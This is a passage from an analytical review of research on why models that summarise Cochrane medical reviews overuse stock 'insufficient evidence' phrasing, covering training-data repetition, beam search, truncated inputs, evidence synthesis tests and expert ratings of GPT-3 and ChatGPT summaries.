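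The examples come from an experiment in which Salkar and colleagues fine-tuned three models (BART, T5 and Pegasus) on each of five collections: CNN and Daily Mail news, BBC news, scientific papers, Reddit posts, and the Cochrane reviews that Wallace and colleagues had assembled. They then tested every fine-tuned model on material from all five collections, which makes 75 combinations of model, training set and test set.

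They measured self-repetition, meaning the reuse of long n-grams across a system's summaries of different inputs. An n-gram of at least four words counts as repeating if it appears in two or more of the summaries. The score for a whole set is the share of summaries that contain at least one repeating n-gram. For a single summary $i$, the score is

$$R_i = \log\left(\sum_{k=1}^{m} N_k + 1\right)$$

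where $m$ is the number of repeating n-grams in the summary and $N_k$ is the number of summaries that contain the $k$th of them. If a summary has two repeating n-grams, one found in 9 summaries and the other in 90, the score is log(100), or about 4.6 with natural logarithms. The logarithm keeps a few extreme phrases from dominating the results.

On Cochrane reviews, the score for the whole set was 0.88 for the human conclusions and between 0.96 and 1.0 for the models trained on them. The difference looks modest because almost any two medical conclusions might share a four-word phrase such as "in the treatment of". The longer n-grams that Wang and colleagues counted distinguish human from machine text much more clearly.

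Salkar and colleagues also measured how much of the human wording was new. In the Cochrane collection, 96% of the four-word sequences in the human conclusions did not appear in the trial abstracts. For Reddit posts the figure was only 3%, because people mostly summarised a post by copying words from it. Models trained on Reddit repeated themselves about as much as people did. A model learning to write Cochrane conclusions has to get most of its phrasing from other reviews' conclusions, because it can't copy that phrasing from the trials.

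To separate the various influences, the researchers fitted a regression to 731,406 summaries, with $R_i$ as the outcome. The predictors were the summary's length, the model, the training set, the test set, and the pairing of training set with test set. These are the coefficients for the training sets:

| Training set | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Cochrane reviews | 2.28 |
| Scientific papers | 1.43 |
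| BBC news | 0.24 |
| CNN and Daily Mail news | 0 (baseline) |
| Reddit posts | −0.37 |

If the logarithm is natural, 2.28 corresponds to about ten times as much repetition as the baseline when the models summarise CNN and Daily Mail articles. The regression adds 2.90 to that figure when a Cochrane-trained model summarises scientific papers, and 2.41 when it summarises Cochrane material. Among the models, BART had by far the largest coefficient (1.79), and its coefficient was still the largest after the researchers limited the length of its summaries.

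Salkar and colleagues trained the same models on different collections, so something about the Cochrane collection must have caused the extra repetition. Formulaic language is a likely cause, but the collection also has fewer than 4,000 training examples, whereas both news collections and the scientific papers have over 200,000 each. Having so few examples may be enough on its own to make a model repeat stock phrases.

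Salkar and colleagues suggest that models may default to stock phrases when the material is unfamiliar. Their statistical test shows that the pairing of training and test set matters. But Cochrane-trained models had one of the largest added coefficients on Cochrane material, so unfamiliar material can't be the whole explanation.

Some repeated phrases do not come from the fine-tuning text. A Pegasus model trained and tested on CNN and Daily Mail articles wrote "click here for all the latest transfer news" in 73 summaries, although the phrase occurs nowhere in that collection. Models trained on scientific papers put "this paper reports the results of an investigation" into news summaries. The full phrase occurs in only two of the 203,037 training papers, but shorter pieces of it are more common, and the models seem to have joined them. In the same way, a medical system may come to use a phrase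 often that only a handful of reviewers wrote, by combining the common parts of their many slightly different sentences about insufficient evidence.

### Repetition and remembered errors

Repeating a phrase does no harm if the phrase is accurate each time. In *Lexical Repetitions Lead to Rote Learning*, Choubey, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) tested whether repetition in the training summaries makes a model ignore its input. They used news, how-to guides and chat conversations, so their results apply to medical summaries only by analogy.

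One example is an article about the congressional investigation of the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. Three models trained on BBC summaries instead described an investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. The training summaries mention that investigation several times.

The researchers first grouped the test articles by the percentage of four-word sequences in each article's human-written summary that also occurred somewhere in the training summaries. All the models scored much better where this overlap was high. On BBC news, scores for shared two-word sequences were up to five times as high in the group with the most overlap as in the group with the least. On CNN and Daily Mail news, the ratio was 1.5. An average over the whole test set therefore overstates how well a model summarizes articles whose summaries need new wording.

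To test whether the repetition was responsible, Choubey and colleagues built training sets with different caps on how often any 4-gram could recur, and trained BART three times on each. A cap of two left only 44,000 of the 204,000 BBC examples. On the test summaries with the least overlap, models trained under the strictest cap reached up to 95% of the score of models trained on all the examples. The extra repetitive examples mainly helped with test summaries that resembled them.

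A cap also shrinks the training set, so the researchers then compared sets of equal size, one with few repetitions and one with many. In all four collections, the repetitive set gave the higher average score (19.35 against 18.33 on BBC news, for example), but the varied set gave the better score on the summaries with the least overlap. If the same holds for Cochrane reviews, a developer who picks the model with the best average score will tend to pick one that has learned the stock phrases.

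The experiment most relevant to unsupported statements used edited articles. The researchers took facts that appeared often in the BBC training summaries, changed or added the corresponding fact in a test article, and checked whether the new summary followed the article. In one article, they changed the date of a painting from 1602 to 1802 and counted it as an error if the summary still called it a 17th-century painting. Each version of the training set had 300 such tests.

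Models trained on all the examples gave the wrong fact in 36% of the tests, compared with 24% for models trained under the strictest cap. However, the models under the strictest cap left the fact out in 41% of the tests. A cap of 25 gave the highest share of correct summaries, 45%, compared with 34% for models trained on all the examples. The training sets again differed in size, but a larger set should normally reduce errors, so size doesn't obviously explain the higher error rate. The tests reused 50 facts and the differences are moderate, so I would not put much weight on the exact figures.

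The edited articles contained the correct fact, but the models still replaced it with a remembered one. Trial abstracts seldom contradict "insufficient evidence" that directly, so models seem likely to override them at least as readily. None of these studies tested this with edited medical trials.

### Choosing the likeliest wording

Learning from repetitive text explains why a model would often write a stock phrase, but not why the phrase would be far more frequent in the output than in the training text. The way a program turns the model's probabilities into text may be part of the reason.

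A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the input and the words so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the words in a text gives the probability of the whole text. A program then picks one text, a step called decoding. It can sample, drawing each word at random in proportion to its probability, or it can search for the most probable text, called the mode.

There are too many possible texts to check, so programs usually approximate the mode, the most likely text, with beam search, which has long been a standard method for models such as BART. With a beam of five, the program keeps the five most likely openings and extends each with every possible next word. It keeps the five most likely results, repeats the step until the texts are complete, and outputs the one with the best score.

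An example with invented numbers shows how this can affect a common phrase. In a training set, 30% of the conclusions have exactly the same wording: "There is insufficient evidence to support this treatment." The other 70% report a finding in one of twenty wordings, each used in 3.5% of the conclusions. A model learns these shares perfectly but gets nothing useful from the trials, so it assigns the same probabilities to these wordings for every new review.

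In the training set, 30% of the summaries have the stock wording, and the other 70% report a finding in one of twenty wordings, at 3.5% each. If the program samples at these rates, about 30 of 100 new summaries will have the stock wording. If it always picks the most likely wording, all 100 will, even though a finding of some sort is more than twice as probable as the stock sentence.

The same thing can happen even when the model learns something from the trials. Suppose that ten of the twenty wordings report a benefit, and that for one review the trials clearly favour the treatment. The model gives 60% to the benefit wordings (6% each), 15% to the stock sentence, and 25% to the remaining ten wordings (2.5% each). By the model's probabilities, a benefit is four times as likely as insufficient evidence. The program still outputs "insufficient evidence", because the stock sentence has a higher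 probability than any single benefit wording.

Real conclusions are much longer than the repeated phrases and name particular treatments, so two of them are almost never identical. Whether a model generates a repeated phrase or a specific finding depends mostly on how probable each opening is. After "There is insufficient", the word "evidence" is nearly certain and "to support" is likely to follow, so the phrase loses little probability as it gets longer. An opening that reports a specific finding loses more, because at almost every step the probability is divided among different drug names, verbs and outcomes.

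Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, show that a model's most likely output can be an extremely rare bad one, even if the model matches its training distribution exactly. Suppose a short sentence has 20 equally good translations, and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training examples contain one of ten equally common bad outputs instead. Each good translation has probability $(1-\varepsilon)/20$ and each bad output has probability $\varepsilon/10$, so the bad outputs become the most likely once $\varepsilon$ exceeds one third. If a scientific abstract could be written in $2^{100}$ equally good ways, the threshold falls to about $8 \times 10^{-30}$. Just above that threshold, sampling would almost never produce a bad output, but an exact search for the most likely text would always produce one.

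The same arithmetic applies to a verdict of insufficient evidence, even though such a verdict isn't noise. It also makes the 500-fold amplification easier to explain. If nearly every specific conclusion in a training set is unique, a phrase that occurs in seven of 3,619 reviews can still be more common than any other conclusion.

Yoshida and colleagues also searched for the exact mode of several models, meaning the single most likely response to a prompt. For LLaMA-7B, a general-purpose model from 2023, the mode was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions. For two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was empty for 16% and 7.7%. LLaMA's non-empty modes were mostly answers to factual questions with a single answer, while the fine-tuned versions tended to have empty modes for open-ended requests. A conclusion about ten trials is open-ended because there are many good ways to write it.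 Chatbots generally use sampling, so this effect should be weaker in them, although common settings that favour likely words move the output partway towards the mode.

### Dull replies and copied sentences

Researchers had already found this problem in conversational systems. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a model on film subtitles in which 0.45% of the sentences contained "I don't know". Four stock replies, two of them beginning with those words, made up 32% of the model's output. When the input was "what is your name?", "I don't know" scored higher than "My name is Robert" or "My name is John", because the possible names split the probability, as the twenty findings do in the toy example. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) explains that "dull responses are dull in the similar way", while more interesting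 replies all differ.

Li and colleagues then changed the rule for choosing a reply, without retraining the model. The usual rule picks the reply $T$ with the highest $\log p(T|S)$, its log probability given the message $S$. Theirs was based on $\log p(T|S) - \lambda \log p(T)$, which penalises replies that are likely whatever the message. On the subtitle data, the number of different words as a share of all words produced more than tripled. The model could evidently produce more specific replies that the usual rule did not select.

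A machine translation experiment isolates the effect more cleanly. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reported that when some training translations are just copies of the original sentence, beam search produces too many copies, and that this could happen even with a perfect model. In *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller and Sennrich (2021) added copies to their training data in amounts from 0.1% to 50%. When about 10% of the training data was copies, about 50% of beam search's output was copies.

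They also tried a different decoding method on the same models. It draws a set of samples, up to 100 in their experiments, and outputs the one most similar to the others on average. The share of copies fell below 10%. The training was identical, so the decoding method must account for the difference. The method rejects copied sentences because they look nothing like the proper translations among the samples. It might do less for medical summaries, where many of the samples could say "insufficient evidence" in nearly the same words.

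The role of beam search in the Cochrane systems is still inferred, because Wang and colleagues analysed finished summaries from several teams without varying the decoding, and Salkar and colleagues changed only the maximum length. The large gap between ITTC-1 and ITTC-2 suggests that decoding is not the only influence, since how a model processes the trials can change its output probabilities before any search begins.

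A simple, direct test would be to run one of these models twice on the same 470 reviews, once with beam search and once with plain sampling. If the stock phrase were about as rare in the sampled summaries as in the training conclusions, that would show that beam search causes the excess. If most of the sampled summaries still contained it, the cause would be the probabilities the model had learned.

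## Missing inputs and failure to combine studies

Learned phrases and beam search help explain why one sentence about insufficient evidence is so common in the summaries, but not why the trial results so often fail to change what the model writes. This may be partly because the input can lack many of those results and most of the reviewers' reasoning. But models also reach wrong conclusions when the input contains everything they need.

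### Trials that did not fit

BART accepts at most 1,024 tokens. An average review in the collection of Wallace and colleagues has ten abstracts of 245 words each, or about 3,200 tokens at the usual 1.3 tokens per English word. Only 32% of that text would fit, or 42% if every word were one token, and the titles go in first and use some of the space. The model therefore lost roughly two thirds of the text of an average review. A review of three trials would just about fit, and a review of thirty would lose about nine tenths.

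After the titles, about 60 words remain for each of the ten trials. Sentences from the start and end of an abstract might fill that space with the trial's aim and conclusion. Most of the numerical results would be missing, because they usually come in between.

When the researchers chose text by giving priority to large, well-conducted trials, the hired doctor's average score for factual agreement rose slightly, from 2.92 to 3.33 out of 5. Marking up the key passages raised it to 3.46, even though the markers add no evidence and take up some of the space, so lack of room was evidently not the only problem.

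PRIMERA, a model designed to summarise several documents at once, accepts 4,096 tokens, enough for an average Cochrane review's abstracts. Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2022), in *LED down the rabbit hole*, fine-tuned several versions of it on the Cochrane collection. No-evidence statements appeared in 35% of one version's summaries and in 65% to 100% of the others'. Giving the model only the last three sentences of each abstract made little difference to the automatic scores after full fine-tuning. The team concluded that the model can find the useful passages by itself, but the scores would also change little if the model made little use of the abstracts.

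An experiment in *Open Domain Multi-document Summarization* (Giorgi, Soldaini and colleagues, 2022) makes the second reading more plausible. It replaced the studies in each Cochrane review with search results. On average, only 17% of the retrieved abstracts belonged to the review, and the searches missed 43% of the review's studies. Yet the summaries' word overlap with the reviewers' conclusions fell only from 17.4 to 17.1. In a similar test on news, the best-known model's score fell from 31.7 to 24.3. Word overlap is a crude measure, since a verdict can change from "effective" to "insufficient evidence" while most of the other words stay the same. A measure based on meaning fell further on the Cochrane reviews, from 23.1 to 21.0. Still, if a model relied heavily on the trials, its scores should have fallen more when so many of them were missing.

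With longer context windows, truncation is no longer a major cause of missing inputs when models summarize abstracts. Giorgi and colleagues had to leave both medical collections out of their test of GPT-3.5, whose window was 4,096 tokens, but current models can take in far more. Full papers can still exceed the context windows of smaller models. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) had to split some inputs for models with windows of 14,000 and 30,000 tokens.

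A model may use the text poorly even when all of it fits in the context window. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, tested 24 models and found that accuracy fell sharply as the input grew. Longer inputs tend to contain more studies, so the questions may also be harder. Adding irrelevant text to the same trials would separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

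### Verdicts that abstracts cannot support

A longer window can't supply information that nobody put into it. Reviewers read full papers and assess the risk of bias, while the models trained on their conclusions received only titles and abstracts. Fine-tuning adjusts a model to maximise

$$\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1},x)$$

where $x$ is the input, $y_t$ is the $t$th token of the reviewers' conclusion, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The formula rewards the model for predicting the conclusion, whether or not the input justifies it.

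Suppose that the study abstracts for 100 reviews all report a clear benefit and mention no problems. In 40 of the reviews, the reviewers found serious flaws in the full papers and wrote "insufficient evidence". Nothing in the abstracts distinguishes these 40 reviews from the rest, so a model that sees only the abstracts can do no better than give that verdict a probability of 40% every time, even with more training on the same abstracts. When the model writes "insufficient evidence", the verdict is unsupported, as in the asthma example, even if it matches the reviewers'.

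Reviewers' findings can't always be traced back to the abstracts of the studies they reviewed. In *M3*, Otmakhova, Verspoor and colleagues (2022) collected 451 reviews about three eye diseases, with the abstracts of about 14 studies per review. They could match findings to supporting sentences for only 233 groups of reviews and studies. Some reviews compared two treatments that the original trials had each compared with placebo. Others relied on tables in the full papers or on calculations across studies. The team also excluded reviews with too many studies to match reliably, so these figures don't show what share of conclusions are impossible to derive from abstracts.

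Polzak and colleagues kept a Cochrane finding only if studies that together made up at least 75% of the weight in the reviewers' analysis provided usable numbers. They discarded findings most often because the relevant abstracts omitted the outcome or gave no clear statistics for it. A model trained on the unfiltered reviews would have to reproduce many such findings despite the missing data.

Salkar and colleagues found that 96% of the four-word sequences in Cochrane conclusions did not appear in the trial abstracts. This doesn't prove that the conclusions relied on information missing from the abstracts, because a paraphrase also produces new sequences. "Children given ibuprofen had less pain than those given placebo" supports "ibuprofen relieves pain in children better than placebo", but the sentences have no four-word sequence in common. The figure for BBC news summaries is 94%, even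 though nobody had assessed those articles for risk of bias. A copied statement can also be unsupported, since a call for larger trials may be justified in the abstract of one small study but not in a summary of ten.

Newer models can receive full papers, and models that are prompted rather than fine-tuned on this task aren't trained to imitate conclusions they can't derive. But some tests still have a mismatch between the inputs and the expected answer. In *Developing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Using One Million Clinical Trials* (2025), a model receives the titles and abstracts of up to 20 studies and has to choose the answer that matches the Cochrane review's main conclusion. A cautious model could lose marks for an answer that fairly reflected the abstracts.

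Giving a model full papers does not guarantee that it will judge the evidence as a reviewer would, either. Polzak and colleagues supplied the full text where they could, for 114 of 329 articles. DeepSeek V3, the most accurate model they tested, matched the reviewers on 92% of questions when every study on its own supported the reviewers' answer, but on only 41% when none did. The researchers interpret this as a failure to question weak studies, and asking models to grade the evidence did not remove the pattern. But DeepSeek V3 was also used to classify which studies agreed with the reviewers. If it misread a study on its own, it probably misread it again in the full set, so the gap partly reflects this method of classification.

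The typical error had also changed. The models tended not to express uncertainty and often gave a definite answer where the reviewers had not. Prompted models that lack the information they need can therefore still reach a wrong verdict, but that verdict is less likely to be an unsupported "insufficient evidence".

### Combining results that conflict

Even with a complete input, a model has to work out what the studies show together. *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models can do this, using Cochrane reviews that contained a meta-analysis. It used RobotReviewer, a program that classifies text about trials, to label whether each summary reported a significant effect. It then compared that label with the meta-analysis result, which counted as significant if its P value was below 0.05.

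The table shows some of the results. Macro-averaged F1 combines the two kinds of error a classifier can make and gives equal weight to the "effect" and "no effect" groups. PlanSum is an older system for summarising opinions. The last two columns come from a further test in which the researchers removed trials to reverse the pooled result.

| Writer | F1 | Accuracy | F1 after removal | Accuracy after removal |
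|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.577 | 68.6% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 0.628 | 64.0% | 0.511 | 53.0% |
| Pegasus | 0.568 | 71.4% | 0.452 | 68.0% |
| PRIMERA | 0.526 | 64.4% | 0.533 | 67.5% |
| LED | 0.490 | 63.1% | 0.510 | 68.4% |
| PlanSum | 0.414 | 68.3% | 0.442 | 74.1% |

The accuracy column is nearly useless because only about a third of the reviews reported a significant effect. A system that always reported no effect would be right about two thirds of the time, with an F1 of about 0.4, and PlanSum's scores are almost exactly the same. On F1, which is more informative, most of the fine-tuned models did slightly worse than the human reviewers, and GPT-4 did slightly better.

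The human score is low partly because RobotReviewer makes mistakes. One review concluded that ibuprofen appears to relieve migraine in children, based on low-quality evidence from two small trials. Its meta-analysis was significant, but RobotReviewer classified the conclusion as reporting no significant difference. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have outscored the human reviewers because it tends to start by stating directly whether the treatment works, which is presumably easier to classify.

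The measure also has only two categories, a serious limitation because "there is insufficient evidence" and "the treatment has no effect" would probably both count as "no significant effect". A stock no-evidence statement would therefore be marked correct whenever the meta-analysis was not significant, even if large trials had shown convincingly that the treatment made no difference.

The reordering test is easier to interpret, because the order of the studies shouldn't affect the conclusion at all. DeYoung and colleagues shuffled the studies in each review 100 times, generated a summary for each order, and recorded the fraction $p$ that reported a significant effect. They then calculated the entropy of $p$,

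$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is written here in bits. It is 0 if every order gives the same verdict and 1 if the verdicts split evenly. If 90 of 100 orders gave one verdict and 10 the other, it would be 0.47.

Among reviews with a significant pooled effect, many of the fine-tuned models changed their verdict when the order of the trials changed. GPT-4 did so less often, though to save money the team tested it on only 100 reviews, with ten orders each. PlanSum also rarely changed its verdict, which is expected because it gives the same verdict for nearly every review. Some of the apparent reversals may be measurement error, since small changes in wording can change the output of the model's classifier. Even so, two readers who gave a fine-tuned model the same trials in different orders could get different answers about whether the treatment worked.

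Giorgi and colleagues found that the order of the studies made no significant difference on the medical collections, which seems to contradict this, but they measured average word overlap with the reviewers' conclusions. That average can stay the same if shuffling corrects some verdicts and makes others wrong. Right and wrong verdicts also share most of their words, so switching between them changes the overlap very little.

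DeYoung and colleagues removed trials from 139 reviews with conflicting results until each meta-analysis should have changed from a significant effect to none, or the reverse. A model that combined the results properly would have changed its conclusion too. GPT-4's F1 fell from 0.628 on the full set of reviews to 0.511 on these, and Pegasus's fell from 0.568 to 0.452, while LED and PRIMERA scored about the same on both. The 139 reviews are harder than the full set because their trials disagree, so part of the drop might have occurred even without the removals.

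A similar test on film reviews gave clearer results, because the proportion of favourable reviews can change gradually. The generated summaries tended to stay favourable or unfavourable until the mix had changed a lot. For medical reviews, DeYoung and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 and the other models may have remembered the published conclusions from their general training, which would make them score well on the original trials and poorly on the altered set.

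The right verdict is not always obvious after trials are removed. If the removals make a pooled result lose its significance, the remaining evidence may be inconclusive, which is not the same as showing no effect. A model that wrote "insufficient evidence" might have described such a set correctly, but the two-way measure had no separate category for that answer.

### When the right sentences are in the input

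Researchers can use the M3 collection to test models on untruncated inputs that contain the evidence for each finding. For each finding, Otmakhova and colleagues gave the models only the sentences from trial abstracts that annotators had matched to it. They checked 30 summaries from each model. The percentages below include both no-evidence statements and summaries that make no claim.

| Base model | Trained on news, or not fine-tuned | Fine-tuned on Cochrane reviews |
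|---|---|---|
| BART | 43% (news) | 70% |
| Pegasus | 30% (news) | 83% |
| PRIMERA | 0% (not fine-tuned) | 87% |

Most findings in M3 are specific, so these rates are far too high. The supporting sentences were in the input and short enough to fit, so training is the most likely cause. Before fine-tuning, PRIMERA avoided no-evidence statements mainly because it copied whole sentences from the studies. Copying worked when the studies agreed but failed when PRIMERA had to combine different results.

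A few isolated sentences are an unusual input for a model trained on whole abstracts, which may have made stock phrases more likely. But better inputs were not enough for a model trained on MS^2 either. With whole abstracts as input, 2% of its summaries were correct on population, intervention, outcome, direction and strength. This rose to 10% with sentences chosen for each review and 14% with sentences chosen for each individual claim. Each percentage is based on 50 summaries.

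The same study tested whether models assign more probability to a true conclusion than to a false one. The researchers created each false conclusion by changing one feature of a reviewer's finding, and kept the input the same. For example, they changed a finding that heavy drinking is linked to a higher risk of an eye disease to say that there is no evidence of a link. The table shows how often the true version scored better, with the lowest and highest results among nine models. Chance would give 50%.

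| Change to the finding | Altered findings | True version scored better |
|---|---|---|
| Word replaced by its opposite, such as "increases" by "decreases" | 196 | 63–87% |
| Negation added or removed | 234 | 50–74% |
| Changed to or from "no effect" | 234 | 51–73% |
| Certainty of the wording changed | 200 | 50–65% |
| Changed to or from "no evidence" | 167 | 9–56% |

The models usually distinguished "increases" from "decreases", but were much worse at detecting a change in certainty. The 9% in the last row is for BART fine-tuned on Cochrane reviews, which in 91% of cases gave the better score to the version that was wrong about whether evidence existed.

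I would not read the last row as a direct measure of how models judge evidence. The score appears to be an average over tokens, so a predictable opening can improve it. Suppose a 20-token finding has an average loss of 3, where a lower loss means more predictable text. Adding "there is no evidence that", which has five tokens with a loss of 1 each, lowers the average to 2.6. But the total loss rises from 60 to 65, so the longer sentence is less probable as a whole.

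This could explain why models with no Cochrane training also did badly. BART scored 25% after training on news and 9% after training on Cochrane reviews, which suggests the reviews made its bias worse. But Pegasus scored 23% after news training and 30% after Cochrane training, and PRIMERA's score barely changed. The summaries the models wrote are better evidence of what Cochrane training does.

### Global attention and the background text

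Most tokens in PRIMERA can attend directly only to nearby text. Normally, only the separators between documents have global attention, which links them directly to the whole input. Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues extended global attention to mentions of populations, interventions and outcomes, hoping that the model would connect the same drug or symptom across trials. This experiment produced ITTC-1 and ITTC-2, which used stock phrases at very different rates.

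The team varied both the attention and the number of training reviews. The table shows the percentage of summaries with a no-evidence statement.

| Tokens with global attention | 10 reviews | 100 reviews | All 3,752 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separators only, medical terms unmarked | 100% | 60% | 35% |
| Separators only, medical terms marked | 95% | 65% | 65% |
| Separators and markers around terms | 70% | 85% | 90% |
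| Separators and the terms themselves | 65% | 100% | 90% |
| Separators, markers and terms | 40% | 75% | 100% |
| Separators and terms, all other text hidden | 35% | 45% | 85% |

After training on all the reviews, every version with extra global attention had a rate of at least 85%. The reviews were the same, so the difference must have come from how the model processed them. The percentages are all multiples of five, which suggests about 20 summaries per version, so small gaps mean little, but the gap between 35% and 100% is too large to dismiss.

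Otmakhova and colleagues suggest that tokens with global attention collect information common to many training documents, at the expense of details specific to the current trials. The summaries did copy less from the input when more tokens had global attention. Another possibility is that giving global attention to the marked medical terms disrupted what PRIMERA had learned before fine-tuning, when only the separators had it. An average input contains more than 200 marked terms, so this was a large change.

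The version in the last row of the table received the names of the populations, treatments and outcomes, but none of the text that connected them. For example, its input could include "drug" and "pain" but not the statement that the drug reduced pain. Its summaries still had the right direction in 40% of cases, the same as the three versions with extra attention and the full text. The versions without extra attention were only somewhat better, at 50–60%. A model can apparently get much of its score by combining the names with a likely verdict.

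Similarly, the MS^2 models mostly reworded the review's background section. Giorgi and colleagues found that copying that section scored 19.5 for word overlap, compared with 19.7 for a trained model. The background text was an easy shortcut, but it can't be the general cause of no-evidence statements, because the Cochrane inputs contain no background section and the models trained on them produced such statements even more often.

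Removing the background section from an MS^2 model's input didn't make it use the studies well either. The 2% to 14% success rates on M3 come from a model tested without that section. When the researchers replaced the background with a short list of the relevant terms, the model copied the list into its sentences, and none of its 50 summaries was fully correct. Word overlap with the reviewers' conclusions still rose from 23.7 to 38.6. The model had been trained with a background section, so a fairer test would be to retrain it without one.

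### Do newer models read the trials?

The best recent evidence that they do comes from Mo and colleagues, who tested nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They took 203 questions from Polzak and colleagues' collection and replaced the treatment in both the question and the trials with household objects, poisons or invented words such as "blirbex". The models had to say whether an outcome was higher, lower or no different with the treatment, or choose "uncertain".

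The models chose "uncertain" more often when they were not given the trials. When they were, they mostly gave the answer the trials supported, even for "blirbex", which they could not have learned about in training. They could still have recognised a trial from its other details, but the simplest explanation is that they used the evidence they were given. If they tended to write "insufficient evidence" regardless of the input, they would have kept choosing "uncertain" even with the trials.

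The models followed the evidence too readily, accepting trials in which the treatment was mustard gas or a toxic dose of cocaine. When asked to be sceptical, they answered "uncertain" more often, but not nearly often enough for such absurd treatments. When summarising real trials, a model may similarly repeat a badly supported claim with confidence.

It is less clear whether newer models have overcome the effect of input order. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, with each set presented in all six possible orders. The summaries were closer in meaning to whichever article came first. Ma did not test medical verdicts, and a summary can be closer to one article without reaching a different conclusion.

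Reordering the evidence can also have a small effect compared with other changes to the input. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) describes a system that combines peer reviews of scientific papers, using a numerical weight for the reliability of each piece of evidence. In a test on 100 papers, adding the weights raised word overlap with the human-written summary by 1.12 points, while sorting the evidence by weight added only 0.21. Telling a model how far to trust each trial may therefore help more than reordering the trials, although word overlap is again a poor measure of whether the verdict is right.

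Grouping the studies has not yet shown a clear benefit for accuracy. Hsu and colleagues sorted medical studies into categories before summarising them. Experts found the summaries clearer, but automatic measures showed no significant improvement.

Mo and colleagues' results also don't show how well current models combine many conflicting trials. The researchers excluded questions that the reviewers had judged uncertain or short of data. The average question had only 2.18 trials, so a model could often answer correctly by reading one trial well.

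## Expert ratings of general-purpose models asked to summarise studies

General-purpose models prompted to summarise medical studies seem more likely to overstate findings than to wrongly say there is no evidence. Experts who rated the summaries mostly complained of claims that were too broad or too favourable, and there are only single examples of summaries wrongly reporting doubt. But most of the rating schemes had no category for false "no evidence" statements, so the ratings can't show how rare that error has become.

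### GPT-3 and 50 Cochrane reviews

*Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)* (Shaib, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested a late-2022 version of GPT-3 on 50 Cochrane reviews. For about 41% of the reviews, the trial abstracts were together too long for the model, so GPT-3 first summarised each abstract separately. It then received all of the summaries, with a question about what they showed on the review's topic.

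Three people with medical training each rated all 50 results. They judged whether the final summary followed from the short summaries and, separately, whether it agreed with the reviewers' published conclusion. Most of the final summaries followed from the short ones, but fewer than half agreed with the reviewers. Agreement among the raters was moderate, with an average kappa of 0.59.

A summary can agree with the trial reports it is based on but differ from the expert reviewers' conclusion, as happened in a review of felbamate, an epilepsy drug. GPT-3's input covered three trials. Two of the reports described the drug as safe and effective. The third trial found no significant reduction in seizures, but its report still described a strong effect after allowing for lower levels of another drug. GPT-3 concluded that felbamate is an effective and safe add-on treatment. The Cochrane reviewers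 had found "no reliable evidence" to support it, because the trials were few, had flawed methods and measured different outcomes.

As in the asthma example, the summary is close to what the trial authors wrote, although it leaves out the third trial's non-significant result.

The two-step method may have made this worse. In a separate test on 100 single trials, GPT-3's summaries were mostly accurate, but the raters noted a missing sample size for 41. If the first step dropped sample sizes as often, GPT-3 wrote many of its final summaries from text that didn't show how small the trials were. The raters also judged support against the short summaries from the first step, not the original abstracts, so anything lost in that step could not lower the final summary's rating.

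Unlike most later rating forms, this one had a category for no-evidence statements. Raters sorted each generated summary and each published conclusion into one of four categories, from not enough evidence for any meaningful conclusion to a substantively helpful treatment. They put most generated summaries in the two categories that indicated a benefit. If a model had written "insufficient evidence" by default, as some of the fine-tuned models apparently did, most of its summaries would have been in the lowest category.

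AI summaries could also turn uncertainty into a finding of no effect. A review of glucocorticoids in fertility treatment found "insufficient evidence" that the drugs influenced clinical outcomes, but according to GPT-3's summary, they do not provide a significant benefit. A patient could reasonably read that as proof that the drugs don't work. Altman and Bland warned in 1995 against confusing a lack of evidence with evidence of no effect.

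Shaib and colleagues also put up to five worked examples in the prompt, each with trial summaries followed by the reviewers' conclusion. They print three of the resulting summaries beside the versions written without examples. All three new summaries call for further research to confirm the findings, and none of the originals does. The conclusions about the treatments hardly changed. The new summaries still described felbamate as effective and safe, and artificial nerve guides as no worse than standard repair, although the reviewers had not supported using the guides over standard repair.

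Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, and in the felbamate review the reviewers themselves had asked for a larger trial. But the cases suggest that a few Cochrane conclusions in a prompt may be enough to bring back the stock call for research, without the reviewers' doubts about the treatment. This is a risk for anyone who pastes in sample conclusions to get the right style.

### Summaries of finished reviews

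Tang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating large language models on medical evidence summarization*, gave models an easier task, which was to summarise the abstract of a Cochrane review without the authors' conclusions. Human reviewers had already combined the trials and often stated how certain the results were, so a model only had to restate what the reviewers had written.

GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT wrote four-sentence summaries of 53 reviews in six medical fields, and one specialist per field rated them. ChatGPT did best when it received only the review's objectives and main results. Fewer than 10% of those summaries contained factual inconsistencies, and fewer than 10% were potentially harmful. When it also received the rest of the abstract, it made more errors and left out more important information. Both conditions used the same reviews, so the difference can't be due to harder questions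 and seems to come from the extra text.

From the specialists' comments, Tang and colleagues drew up a list of error types:

| Error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The summary conflicts with the review's results | Antipsychotics described as effective for psychosis in dementia, where the review found a negligible effect |
| Certainty illusion | The summary sounds more certain, or less certain, than the review | Moderate-certainty evidence presented as low-quality |
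| Fabricated error | Nothing in the source supports or refutes the statement | Exercise for neck pain credited with better quality of life, which the review did not mention |
| Attribute error | A detail is invented, missing or wrong | Four trials reported instead of two |

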